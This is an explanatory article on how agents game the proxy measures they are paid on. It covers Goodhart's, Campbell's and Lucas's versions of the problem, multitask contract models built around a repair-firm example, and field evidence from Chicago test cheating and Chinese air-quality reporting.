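# Gaming of proxy metrics by strategic agents, Goodhart's law and robust contracts

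## What does it mean to game a measure, and what does Goodhart's law say about it?

To game a measure is to raise it for the money, rank or praise attached to it, in ways that serve its purpose less than the figure suggests. Economists study the problem as part of contract theory, the study of how one party should pay another whose conduct it cannot fully see. In public debate, people more often call it Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and usually summarize the law as saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. This summary conflates several effects that have different causes, and some of these effects do not involve gaming.

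### A repair firm on £40 a ticket

Suppose a housing association pays a repair firm £40 for every ticket the firm closes. In contract theory, the association is the *principal*, the party that wants something achieved and sets the incentive, and the firm is the *agent*, the party that responds to it. The association's *goal* is homes where the heating keeps working, but it can't measure whether a boiler will last the next three winters. It therefore pays for the number of closed tickets, which is a *proxy*, a quantity that it can count and that it hopes will follow the goal.

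In economics, the *contract* is the rule that sets the firm's pay for each possible count of tickets. A flat £40 a ticket is a *linear contract*, and adding a monthly retainer of £1,000 would make it *affine*. The rule can depend only on what both sides can observe, and much of what matters is hidden from the association. A fitter can replace a worn valve or wrap it in tape. Either way the drip stops, the ticket closes and the firm collects its £40, and the association doesn't know which repair it bought. Economists call this *hidden action*. If the association could watch every job, it would require the new valve in the contract, and the ticket count would hardly matter.

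Two assumptions about the agent matter a lot in the theory. *Limited liability* means that the firm's pay can never fall below zero, so the association cannot bill it after a terrible month. *Risk neutrality* means that the firm cares only about its average pay, so it values a guaranteed £4,000 as much as an even chance of £3,000 or £5,000. A risk-neutral agent that could cover any loss would be easy to deal with wherever the goal itself has a market price. The principal could sell it the whole business for a fixed fee, and the agent would have no reason to skimp, because it would keep every pound that good work earns and lose every pound that bad work costs. Limited liability rules out that sale, because the agent cannot cover the losses of a bad year. In the repair case the sale would not help much anyway, because the association could hand over only a stream of ticket payments, not the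 tenants' comfort.

Suppose the number of closed tickets rises from 100 one month to 130 the next. Ten of the extra tickets are real work, because the firm hired another fitter and properly repaired more faults. Eight are gaming, because the firm has started to record some single jobs as two. Seven come from choosing easy cases, as the firm fixes loose handles and dead bulbs first and leaves a failing boiler until last. The other five are luck, because a windy week loosened a lot of gutter brackets. The association sees only the total of 130 and pays £5,200.

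In the strict sense, gaming is an action that an agent takes because a proxy carries a reward, and that raises the proxy by more than it advances the goal. Gaming can be a matter of degree. A taped valve holds for a month or two, so the tenant benefits, but much less than the closed ticket implies. Motive also matters. A fitter who uses tape because he never learned to change a valve is bad at his job, but he isn't gaming the measure.

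Choosing easy cases is an awkward fit for this definition. A firm that reorders its queue to raise its count meets the definition, even though every ticket is honest and every job is sound. American employment offices had the same problem when they rated staff on the number of people they placed in work. Staff concentrated on the clients who needed the least help, a tactic that became known as creaming. It should be treated separately from double booking because an inspector who reopened a random sample of closed tickets would catch the double bookings but find nothing wrong with the queue. The association can account for luck without an inspector, by discounting the figure.

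### A joke about money

Goodhart's law began in monetary policy. Around 1970 the Bank of England wanted to know whether it could predict the demand for money, the amount that households and firms hold at given incomes and interest rates. If so, it could rely on interest rates and drop its direct limits on bank lending. In his memoir *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank's estimates showed a quite stable relationship for both M1, a narrow measure of money, and £M3, a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. A further Bank study concluded that equations for money demand were accurate enough to be "a useful guide for monetary policy". Hacche quoted that phrase in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* when he reviewed the findings in light of later events.

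The Bank lifted the controls in 1971, and over the next two years £M3 grew far faster than incomes and interest rates could explain, so its equation failed within a couple of years of being estimated. Critics blamed loose policy. Goodhart puts more weight on the banks, which were now free to compete for large deposits and offered such good rates that some borrowers could, arguably, profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money. The equation for M1, meanwhile, continued to predict it well. Goodhart was most intrigued by the pattern abroad. In most developed countries these equations generally performed badly between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

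He turned this into a joke for a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in 1975. The paper is easiest to find as a reprint, Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*. In it he wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by someone who wants to use it for control. In a first-person note that a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the line a throwaway with "some limited empirical observation" behind it and no deeper analysis. He has not always quoted himself exactly. The memoir leaves out "tend to", while Goodhart (2006), an article on inflation in the euro area, goes back to the cautious wording. The caution is worth keeping, since every incentive would be useless if regularities always collapsed under pressure.

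The case behind Goodhart's law involved surprisingly little gaming, given what the law later became. Nobody paid British banks for a high £M3. They sought deposits because deposits had become profitable, and on Goodhart's account the old equation failed largely because the Bank of England had changed the conditions under which it held.

### Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

The best-known version comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the audit of British universities. Following an essay by Keith Hoskin on accountability, she wrote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's sentence is about a relationship between two series, such as money and income, while Strathern's is about how well a single measure tells cases apart, and it leaves out Goodhart's qualifier "tend to". Her example is the upper second-class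 degree, which distinguishes less between students the more people come to expect one, even if no student cheats.

The setting Strathern wrote about has since produced many examples of gaming in the strict sense. *When university metrics backfire*, from the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, describes academics and managers who manage their publication portfolios, optimise teaching indicators and respond strategically to student satisfaction surveys. Some do so defensively, to survive in a demanding system. Some later readings of the law are looser. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, quotes Strathern's sentence, but first describes the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour. This claim is broader because it applies even when the measure is not a target.

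Donald Campbell, an American social scientist, had a similar idea at about the same time as Goodhart, and arguably earlier. Campbell's law, as quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), is that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt the indicator becomes, and the more likely the indicator is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The second claim goes beyond Goodhart and Strathern, who describe damage to the information but not to the process being measured.

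Police clearance rates, the share of crimes that a force counts as solved, illustrate both halves. In the 1960s, an American force under pressure over its rate could leave complaints off the books until it had solved them, which made the rate less informative. It could also treat a burglar more leniently the more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, including some he probably hadn't committed. Courts then gave out the wrong sentences, and burglars the police were no longer looking for stayed free.

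Of these authors only Lucas had a formal theory. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, attacked the habit of estimating equations from past data and then using them to simulate policies that nobody had yet tried. His argument is a syllogism. The equations of an economic model summarise the decision rules of people who are doing the best they can; the best rule depends on how people expect prices, incomes and policy to behave; so a change of policy changes the equations. The best-known application is to the trade-off between inflation and output. In simplified form his model is

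output = normal output + *b* × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

Suppose *b* is one half and people expect 2 per cent inflation. In years when inflation happens to reach 4 per cent, output is 1 per cent above normal, so an economist with many years of such data finds that higher inflation reliably goes with higher output. If a government relies on this pattern and holds inflation at 4 per cent permanently, it gets the extra output only until people expect 4 per cent. After that, the bracket averages zero and output returns to normal, but inflation is twice as high as before.

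In Lucas's account, the old equations can fail without anyone manipulating a statistic, because workers and firms revise their expectations. Lucas also held that short-term forecasts from these equations may stay quite good, and that economists can even evaluate policy if they model behaviour as a function of the policy rule and the government announces the rule so that people understand it.

Goodhart thinks his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and goes a little further, because it also applies to the authorities. An authority that has set a target wants to show success, so it may change its own conduct or ignore manipulation by the people it regulates. In the repair case, the manager who introduced the £40 ticket may be the person in the association least likely to ask why tickets have risen by 30 per cent.

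### Four mechanisms, one of which needs an agent

By the 2010s, the name "Goodhart's law" covered so many different effects that Manheim and Garrabrant set out to classify them. They imagine a regulator (the principal) who cares about a goal *G*, can see only a metric *M*, and accepts only states of the world in which *M* reaches some threshold. They define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse, and they distinguish four kinds.

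*Regressional* Goodhart can arise from noise alone. If *M* equals *G* plus a random error, selecting for high *M* also selects for high error. Height helps in basketball, but a coach who picks the tallest candidate will probably not get the best player.

In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. An anemometer may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so a formula that links its readings to storm damage can fit well on ordinary days but fail on the days that matter. This can happen even when the instrument is accurate, because a straight line fitted to part of a gentle curve becomes wrong far enough along the curve.

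*Causal* Goodhart arises when the regulator acts on the system instead of only selecting from it. For example, a planner might use wind measurements to site windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. This can happen even if the planner understood the original relationship perfectly, because building the windmills changes it.

In the *adversarial* variant, a second party has aims of its own. In the stock example, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the payment as adding the regulator's metric to the agent's existing aim. The agent then looks for a cause of the metric that the regulator had left out or assumed was constant, such as cobra farming or the double booking of repair jobs.

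Only this last variant needs anyone to respond to an incentive. Neither the wind at a windmill site nor a tall man's height is such a response. Yet the agent introduces no new statistical mechanism. In a reply beneath *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, an online critique of the scheme, Manheim argues that every failure with several parties is one that a single party could suffer, brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. The paper fits that reading, since its agents do their damage by pushing a system to extremes, adding to the noise or intervening on the metric. So if the housing association finds a bad relationship between tickets and repairs, that is not, on its own, evidence that the firm has done anything wrong.

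### A score of 4 that predicts a 2

A numerical example illustrates the regressional case. Suppose the association scores many repair firms by how many tickets each closes relative to the average firm. The score is the sum of the goal, which is lasting repairs relative to the average, and an error, which covers everything else that affects the count, such as windy weeks and streets full of easy jobs. Assume the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and the same variance. If one firm scores 4, how far above average are its lasting repairs likely to be?

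The answer is 2. Goal and error have identical distributions, so on average each supplies half of any given total. In general,

expected goal = score × (variance of goal) ÷ (variance of goal + variance of error),

and with equal variances the fraction is one half. If the error had only a third of the goal's variance, the fraction would be three quarters and the firm on 4 would have an expected goal value of 3. There is scatter around these averages. With a standard deviation of 2 for each part, the chance that the firm on 4 has really delivered 4 or more is about 8 per cent. Nobody has gamed anything, and the association that takes the score at face value still overrates its star firm by a factor of two.

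The score is still useful, because a firm that scores 4 has, on average, a full point more real value than a firm that scores 2. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* goes further and argues that the regressional case is not Goodhart's law at all, because the measure was imperfect before anyone selected on it and is no worse afterwards. The post would reserve the name for failures beyond the error that any imperfect measure carries.

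That objection is mostly right for these numbers, since the fraction of one half holds at a score of 8 just as it does at 4. But the correlation is lower within the selected group. It is 0.71 across all firms and only about 0.38 among the top tenth by score, because the scores there cover a narrow range while the scatter around the line is just as wide. An association that looked only at its best-scoring firms could easily conclude, mistakenly, that its measure had stopped working.

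Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional effect the most fundamental of the four because it affects every inexact metric. A follow-up post by Manheim, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, nonetheless classes it among the mistakes that people should be able to avoid. The two positions are compatible, because a principal who knows the variances can allow for the gap between score and goal even though the gap can't be eliminated. How well this works depends on the assumption of normal distributions, and errors with heavier tails can remove most of the benefit.

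Gaming, by contrast, changes the fraction. Suppose the firms know that a bonus depends on the score, and they pad it by amounts that are independent of the goal but have the same variance. The goal now accounts for a third of the variance in the score instead of half, and a firm that stands 4 above the new average has an expected goal value of 1.3. This is at least a partial collapse of the kind that Goodhart's sentence describes, and a statistician could look for it by estimating the relationship before and after the bonus. The test would miss the gaming if every firm padded by the same amount. The ranking would stay the same, but the association would pay too much in bonuses. The calculation also leaves out the hours that padding takes away from repairs, which is where multitask theory starts.

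Goodhart's law, in all its wordings, gives the direction of the damage but not its size. The housing association paid £1,200 for its thirty extra tickets and got ten more sound repairs along with some small jobs. If it cares only about those ten, they cost £120 each, which is worth paying if a sound repair is worth £200 to the association but not if it is worth £100. Besides that value, the association would have to know what the firm would have done at £20 a ticket, at £60, or on a flat retainer without tickets. That means treating the agent's behaviour as a function of the rule, much as Lucas wanted economists to treat the public's response to policy. Contract theory starts from there and is used to work out how much harm a given incentive does and which incentive is best despite that harm.

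## How does paying for a proxy redirect an agent's effort?

An agent whose pay depends on a proxy focuses on the activities that raise the proxy with the least effort. The harm to the principal depends on how much these activities differ from the ones that benefit the principal, and on whether effort on one activity makes the others harder to do.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described this informally in 1975. His examples included politicians, soldiers, doctors and orphanage directors, and he blamed, among other things, a fascination with "objective" criteria and an overemphasis on highly visible behaviour. An updated version, Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, opens with the remark that most organisms find out which activities earn rewards and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting everything else. Economists had no model of this at the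 time. In their standard theory, the agent chose a single level of effort, more effort always meant more of what the principal wanted, and the main reason to keep a bonus small was that the agent disliked risk. In a survey of the theory, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, Gibbons (2001) admits to "continuing embarrassment" that this classic model cannot even express the problem in Kerr's title.

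### Effort follows the measure

Models of how paying for a proxy redirects effort date from the early 1990s. George Baker (1992) studied pay based on one imperfect measure, and Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie (1994) developed the multitask version that most later work uses.

The repair firm can put effort into several activities, in amounts *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, …). The value to the housing association is *f*·*a*, or *f*₁*a*₁ + *f*₂*a*₂ and so on, where *f*₁ is the value of one more unit of the first activity. The measure is the ticket count, *P* = *g*·*a* + ε, where *g*₁ is how much one more unit of the first activity adds to the count and ε is luck, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The firm's pay is *s* + *bP*, a retainer *s* plus a bonus rate *b* on the count. Effort costs the firm half the sum of the squared amounts, ½|*a*|², so each extra unit of an activity costs more than the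 last. The firm values a risky income at its average less ½*rb*²σ², where *r* is its dislike of risk.

One more unit of activity *i* earns the firm *bg*ᵢ and costs it *a*ᵢ, so the firm increases each activity until the two are equal, which gives *a* = *bg*. The association's values *f* do not appear in this expression. A higher bonus rate *b* increases effort but does not change the mix, which stays in proportion to *g*.

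Value minus the costs of effort and risk is the surplus that the two sides have to share:

surplus = *b*(*f*·*g*) − ½*b*²(|*g*|² + *r*σ²).

It is largest at

best *b* = (*f*·*g*) ÷ (|*g*|² + *r*σ²).

The retainer drops out because it only divides the surplus. If the association could dictate effort directly, it would ask for *a* = *f*, and the surplus would be ½|*f*|². Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the best bonus achieves a fraction of this equal to

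cos²θ × |*g*|² ÷ (|*g*|² + *r*σ²),

where θ is the angle between *f* and *g* drawn as arrows. The first factor is the loss from paying for the wrong things and the second the loss from risk, the same two features, distortion and risk, by which Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, characterises any performance measure.

The association wants effort at the tip of the arrow *f*, but a bonus can move the firm only along the line of *g*. If risk is ignored, the best bonus puts effort at the point on that line nearest the tip of *f*, and the surplus lost is half the squared distance between the two points. When the angle between *f* and *g* is 0°, the association loses nothing. It loses half the attainable surplus at 45°, three quarters at 60° and all of it at 90°. The length of *g* doesn't affect the loss, since an association that counted half-tickets would double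 *g*, halve *b* and get the same work.

### Double booking with numbers

Suppose the first activity is real repairs and the second is double booking. Each unit of repairs adds 1 to value and 1 to the count, while each unit of double booking adds nothing to value and *k* to the count, so *f* = (1, 0) and *g* = (1, *k*). Without risk, a firm paid at bonus rate *b* does *b* units of repairs and *bk* units of double booking, and the surplus is *b* − ½*b*²(1 + *k*²). The surplus is largest when *b* = 1/(1 + *k*²), where it equals 1/(2(1 + *k*²)).

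| *k* | Best bonus rate | Real work | Gaming | Surplus at the best rate | Surplus at *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.5 |

With *k* = 2, even the best contract leads the firm to put twice as much effort into double booking as into repairs. The association could stop the gaming by dropping the bonus, but it would give up a surplus of 0.1. Paying at full strength is far worse, because the firm then does one unit of real work and two of gaming, at a cost of 2.5, to produce value of 1. In general, any bonus above twice the best rate, which is 0.4 here, is worse than no bonus.

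The loss in the table comes from effort wasted on padding and from the real repairs that a cautious bonus no longer induces. The association does not overpay, because it knows *k*, expects a padded count and sets the retainer accordingly. However, the retainer may have to be negative. At *k* = 2 and *b* = 0.2, the firm earns 0.2 in bonuses for effort that costs it 0.1, and the association can recover the difference only by charging a fee, which limited liability forbids. If the firm's alternatives are worth nothing to it, the association's best linear contract then has no retainer and a bonus rate of 0.1, half the earlier rate, and leaves the association with 0.05.

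Risk reduces the harm from gaming. If *r*σ² is 5, the best surplus is about 0.083 with no gaming and 0.05 with *k* = 2, so gaming removes 40 per cent of the surplus, compared with 80 per cent before. Risk aversion alone lowers the bonus rate to a sixth, and such a weak bonus gives the firm little reason to pad.

The same arithmetic applies to choosing easy cases. In Baker's 1992 model, the agent learns how much effort will add to value and to the measure on each occasion before deciding how hard to work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) point out in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that effort on each kind of occasion can then be treated as a separate activity. Suppose half the firm's days are boiler days, when a unit of effort adds 3 to value and 1 to the count, and half are light-bulb days, when it adds 1 to value and 3 to the count. The firm works three times as hard on the bulb days.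 Although every ticket is honest, the best bonus rate, 0.6, secures only 36 per cent of the surplus that the association could have if it directed the work itself.

### A perfect correlation can hide a large *k*

Suppose that before introducing its bonus, the association had checked the ticket count against a careful survey of its boilers. The firm was then on a flat retainer and did more repairs in some months than in others. It had no reason to double-book, so the correlation between the ticket count and the value of its work was 1. The correlation would have been 1 whether *k* was 0, 2 or 20, because *k* describes an action the firm was not taking. If the association treats the correlation as proof that *k* is zero, it will pay the bonus at full strength, and if *k* is actually 2, the bonus will destroy 1.5 units of surplus.

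Correlation therefore differs from *alignment*, the closeness of the arrows *f* and *g*. Alignment describes how value and measure each change when the agent tries harder, whereas correlation describes how they moved together under the old rules, for whatever reason. Gibbons, drawing on Baker, gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's stock price. The business cycle moves both, so they may be highly correlated, yet a manager who earns a bonus on earnings has reason to neglect the long-term projects that the stock price reflects. Conversely, a ticket count that varies widely with luck may correlate poorly with good repairs and still be an excellent basis for pay, provided that no form of gaming raises it and the firm doesn't mind risk.

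The association needs to know how value and count respond to the bonus, and in this model a small pilot is enough to find out. If *k* is 2 and the association raises the bonus rate by 0.1, the count rises by 0.5 and value by 0.1. The best bonus rate is the gain in value divided by the gain in count, or 0.2. Someone has to measure value during the pilot, perhaps a surveyor who reopens a sample of jobs. The firm must also not suspect that its behaviour will set its future rate, or it will pad less until the pilot is over. Courty and Marschke (2008), in *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures*, base a field test on a related comparison, how the relationship between measure and goal changes when an organisation introduces the measure.

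### When gaming takes time from real work

So far we have treated the effort needed for double booking and for repairs as separate, so double booking wasted effort without making repairs any harder. In practice, a fitter who spends part of the afternoon splitting one job into two records has less time left to repair boilers.

If each unit of gaming raises the cost of a further unit of real work by *c*, a number between 0 and 1, and vice versa, the bonus produces *b*(1 − *ck*)/(1 − *c*²) of additional real work. With *k* = 2 and *c* = ½, that is zero, so the association pays a bonus and gets only double booking. If *c* is any larger, the firm does fewer repairs than it did on the flat retainer. A bonus is therefore worth paying only if *ck* is less than 1. This condition is stricter than the one for separate costs, where some positive bonus always helps as long as *f* and *g* are less than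 90° apart.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's main model is an extreme case of this competition, in which the agent cares how much total attention he gives but not how he divides it among tasks. They also assume that people like to work up to a point, so an employee on a fixed wage will work some hours and willingly divide them as the principal asks. In their example of a builder remodeling a home, the homeowner can measure whether the work is finished on time but not the builder's care, courtesy or helpful advice, and the job is worthless to the homeowner without any care.

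Suppose the builder happily works 8 hours a day and finds each hour beyond that more unpleasant than the last. The value of the job is £10 × √(hours on care × hours on speed). On a fixed wage, the homeowner asks for four hours of each and gets £40 of value. Now she adds a bonus of £1 for each hour's worth of speed. Because only speed earns the bonus, the builder moves every hour to speed, perhaps adds a ninth, and produces nothing of value. A bonus of one penny would also reduce care to zero. A penalty on speed also reduces the value to zero, because the builder then spends all eight hours on care. Fixed pay therefore beats every linear bonus, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

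The proof needs all of its assumptions. If an hour on one task only partly substitutes for an hour on another, the bonus should usually shrink without disappearing. Holmstrom and Milgrom work this out for teachers, with basic skills that tests can measure and higher-order thinking that they can't. Without risk, the best bonus rate on test results is

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the marginal values of teaching basic skills and teaching thinking. *C*₁₂ is the amount by which teaching one raises the marginal cost of teaching the other, and *C*₂₂ is how fast the marginal cost of teaching thinking rises as teachers do more of it. If both values and *C*₂₂ are 1, raising *C*₁₂ from 0 to 0.5 cuts the best rate from 1 to 0.5. If practice in one makes the other easier, so that *C*₁₂ is −0.5, the best rate is 1.5. In this model, opponents of test-based pay are therefore right if the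 two kinds of teaching compete strongly enough, but wrong if they support each other. The formula applies only if teachers do some teaching of thinking without a bonus for it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use their result to explain why commercial building contracts often reward timely completion while home remodelling contracts seldom do, even though remodelling delays are common and disruptive. Commercial work is more standardised, so the buyer can check quality as well as the date. This is plausible, but they also mention that homeowners keep changing the design, which would soon void any agreed date.

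### Changing the job instead of the bonus

An employer can encourage an unmeasured task without paying for it, by making competing tasks less attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom draw several conclusions from this about how firms organise work.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of job design, an employer with two identical workers and many small tasks should make each task the responsibility of only one worker, because paying both a bonus on the same noisy measure would expose both to its risk. The employer should give the hardest tasks to measure to one worker and the easiest to the other, who should also get strong incentives and a heavier workload. The housing association could pay one firm by the ticket for bulbs and door handles and put another on a retainer to look after boilers. It could not split the taped valve repair this way, because speed and care are part of the same job, and Holmstrom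 and Milgrom acknowledge that some tasks can't be separated.

If the employer can't split the job, it can restrict what else the worker does. It can safely let a salesperson on commission make personal calls during office hours, because time spent on them reduces her income. An official on a fixed wage loses no income by making them, so the employer has more reason to ban them. On this view, the rigid rules of a bureaucracy may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. An employer may even ban a private activity that is worth more per hour than one it allows, if workers would be tempted to spend far too long on it.

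The value of equipment or customer goodwill is hard to track from year to year. If the firm owns the asset, a bonus on current output tempts the worker to neglect or abuse it, so the firm should pay a fixed wage. A worker who owns the asset has good reason to protect it, perhaps too much, so he needs a strong incentive to produce as well. Worker ownership is better when the worker doesn't mind risk much and luck has little effect on output figures or asset values. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to fast food, where franchisees typically kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants usually had no explicit incentive pay. They also cite Anderson and Schmittlein's research on the electronics industry, where difficulty in measuring individual sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales force. Both patterns fit the theory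 but don't show that it is the right explanation. For the sales forces, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest either that the employer takes over the goodwill or that it can more easily stop employees from selling rival products.

Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, propose changing the person instead of the job. They consider a manager who divides resources between profit, which is measured well, and social impact, which is measured badly. A bonus on profit leads the manager to put too much into profit, but a weaker bonus would make him respond less to his private knowledge of which projects will be profitable. So it can be best to appoint someone who cares more about impact than the owners do, and then give him a strong profit incentive. If the owners could observe everything, this bias would only cost them money, and even in the model too strong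 a bias does harm. In the repair firm, this would mean hiring a fitter who is fussier about valves than the association would like and paying him a good rate per ticket.

### Linear pay, separate costs and a known *g*

These models assume linear contracts, in which pay rises in a straight line with the measure. In the older theory, which has a single kind of effort, linear contracts generally aren't the best. James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that paying a high wage above some hurdle and a much lower one below it can beat every linear contract. In 1987, Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that a linear contract is best in a model where the agent acts continuously and can watch the running total. Gibbons considers their assumptions quite strong and thinks the more useful lesson is that hurdles create their own kind of gaming. A firm that has passed its monthly target by the 20th can ease off until the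 1st. At H.J. Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, and they produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying early for services.

The loss from misalignment hardly depends on the shape of pay. Under any rule based on the count alone, the firm will reach whatever average count it aims for at the lowest cost. If costs are separate and quadratic, it does this by putting in effort in proportion to *g*, so the best surplus is still at most cos²θ times what the association could get by directing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for fixed pay depends more on the shape of pay. If the homeowner could measure speed exactly, she could pay a lump sum for four hours' worth of speed and nothing extra for more. The builder would then be content to spend his other four hours on care, and she would do as well as with a fixed wage, though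 no better. But if luck also affects the measure, another hour on speed always improves his chance of the lump sum, and care falls to zero again. *Multitask principal-agent problems* (Bond and Gomes, 2009) finds that in a different class of multitask problems the best schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in the setting can upset them.

The assumption that tasks have separate and equal costs matters more, including for the choice between measures. Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics*, proves that, of two measures equally affected by luck, the one perfectly aligned with the association's goal is in general the better choice only if all tasks are equally difficult and effort on one has no effect on the cost of another. Budde gives a simple counterexample. Only the first of two activities has value, but each makes the other easier.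 One measure tracks the first activity alone, and another counts both equally, with proportionately more noise. The second measure delivers three quarters of the attainable surplus if the agent is risk-neutral, although the angle between *f* and *g* implies that it can deliver only half. If the agent dislikes risk enough, it beats the perfectly aligned measure. With a risk-neutral agent who can bear losses, a perfectly aligned measure still delivers all the attainable surplus, whatever the costs.

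The hardest assumption to defend is that the principal knows *g*. An association that doesn't know *k* can still choose a sensible bonus rate if it can assign probabilities to the possible values. If it thinks *k* is equally likely to be 0 or 2, and the firm knows which, the best rate is one third. The average, *k* = 1, would give a rate of one half, which is too high because the harm rises with the square of *k*. But an association that has never imagined double booking can't assign a probability to it. If nothing limits how easily the firm can inflate the count, no positive rate is safe, because even a rate of 0.01 does worse than flat pay once *k* exceeds about 14.

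## How often and how strongly do people game the measures they are paid on?

In the model of the repair firm, the damage depends on how much easier it is to raise the count than to do the work. Field evidence can give some idea of how much easier it is, but the rewarded figure alone is not enough, because a padded count looks the same as an honest one. The useful studies have a second measure of the goal, such as a supervised retest, a satellite measurement or a secret inspection. Their results range from outright fabrication to incentives that worked much as intended.

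### Altered answer sheets and pollution readings

In 1996 Chicago's public schools raised the stakes of a multiple-choice test, the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. The district put a school on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached national norms in reading. If the school then failed to improve, the district could close it and dismiss the staff. The district also began to hold back pupils in some grades who missed a minimum score. School staff handled the answer sheets after the test, officially to erase stray marks.

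Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on at least one of four tests in 3.4 to 5.6 per cent of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs used for two signs of cheating. The first sign was a jump in a class's scores that faded the next year. The second was an improbable pattern of answers, such as half the class giving the same answers to a run of hard questions. The two signs are almost unrelated in honest classes, so an excess of classes with both suggests cheating. The data covered every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000, in more than 40,000 classes.

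In spring 2002 the district let Jacob and Levitt check their method for detecting cheating by retesting over 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the original test. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous year, twice the city average of 14.3. On the retest, that gain shrank to 12.6 points, and the gain in mathematics fell from 30.0 to 19.3. Classes with large gains but unsuspicious answers kept nearly all of those gains. Jacob and Levitt therefore conclude in *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2003) that their method can tell cheating from outstanding teaching.

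Cheating in Chicago was therefore uncommon, but it raised scores a lot where it happened. If 5 per cent of classes each added 16 false points, they would inflate the city's average reading gain by only 0.8 points. But the 5 per cent is probably too low. When Jacob and Levitt doctored answer sheets, correcting six answers for half of each class, their method caught fewer than 60 per cent of the altered classes. When they corrected three answers for a quarter of each class, it caught 4 per cent. They also didn't count teachers filling in blanks at the end of the test, which seems to have been common.

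Teachers cheated more where the incentives to cheat were stronger. In classes one standard deviation below average, each of the two policies raised the rate of detected cheating on a given test by roughly half a percentage point, from a base of 1.1 per cent. Stronger classes, where neither policy posed much of a threat, showed no significant change. Cheating was 65 per cent less likely in mixed-grade classes, where a teacher would have had to doctor two different tests. The district didn't assign its policies at random, so this evidence comes from comparing weak classes with strong ones.

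Chinese cities had even more control over their figures. The central government judged local leaders partly on air quality, but local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without outside validation. Between 2012 and 2014 the government connected the monitoring stations to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time. The instruments that measured PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, did not change.

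In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and just after the switch. Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average afterwards, while satellite measurements of haze showed no jump, so the old figures had been leaving out about a third of the pollution. A working-paper version also estimated the jump separately for 74 cities and found significant underreporting in 33. Poorer and more polluted cities underreported more. Readings of nitrogen dioxide, which seldom determined a city's rating, rose by only 6 per cent.

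Automation also brought stricter rules on how many hours of readings a station needed, but Greenstone and colleagues found that these rules could not have produced the jump. Cities could also switch early, perhaps in a season when cleaner air would hide the change, but the jump was larger, at 57 micrograms, in the cities that waited for their deadline. Earlier work with a different method also suggests that the practice was widespread. Ghanem and Zhang (2013), in *'Effortless Perfection'*, examined daily readings from 2001 to 2010 and found that about half of the cities reported dubious levels around the cut-off for a "blue-sky day".

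Automation did not end the manipulation. City staff still ran the stations, and some sprayed water near the sensors. In Xi'an, officials stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government therefore handed the stations to six private firms. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that cities then began giving other business to the firms that ran their monitors. The probability that a city had awarded its own monitoring firm a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After these deals, the stations' pollution readings fell while the satellite measure stayed the same.

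By the researchers' rough calculation, collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in cities that signed such contracts. Cities chose when to sign, so this is not an experiment, and satellite data are much less precise than ground-station data. But contracts became more common only where the city's leader was still young enough for promotion, which is difficult to explain without the incentive. The underlying goal suffered too, because cities took less action against air pollution from firms within 15 kilometres of a monitor.

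### Choosing the date

An agent can also game a measure by choosing when to report outcomes, without falsifying any. The Job Training Partnership Act funded training for disadvantaged Americans in the 1980s and 1990s and rewarded training agencies for results such as the share of trainees in work. Agencies had some choice over when to report each trainee's outcome. Suppose an agency needs 60 placements per 100 trainees to earn its award. If it has already reached 70 near the end of the year, it can report its unemployed trainees now and start the next year without them. If it has reached only 58, it would do better to delay reporting them.

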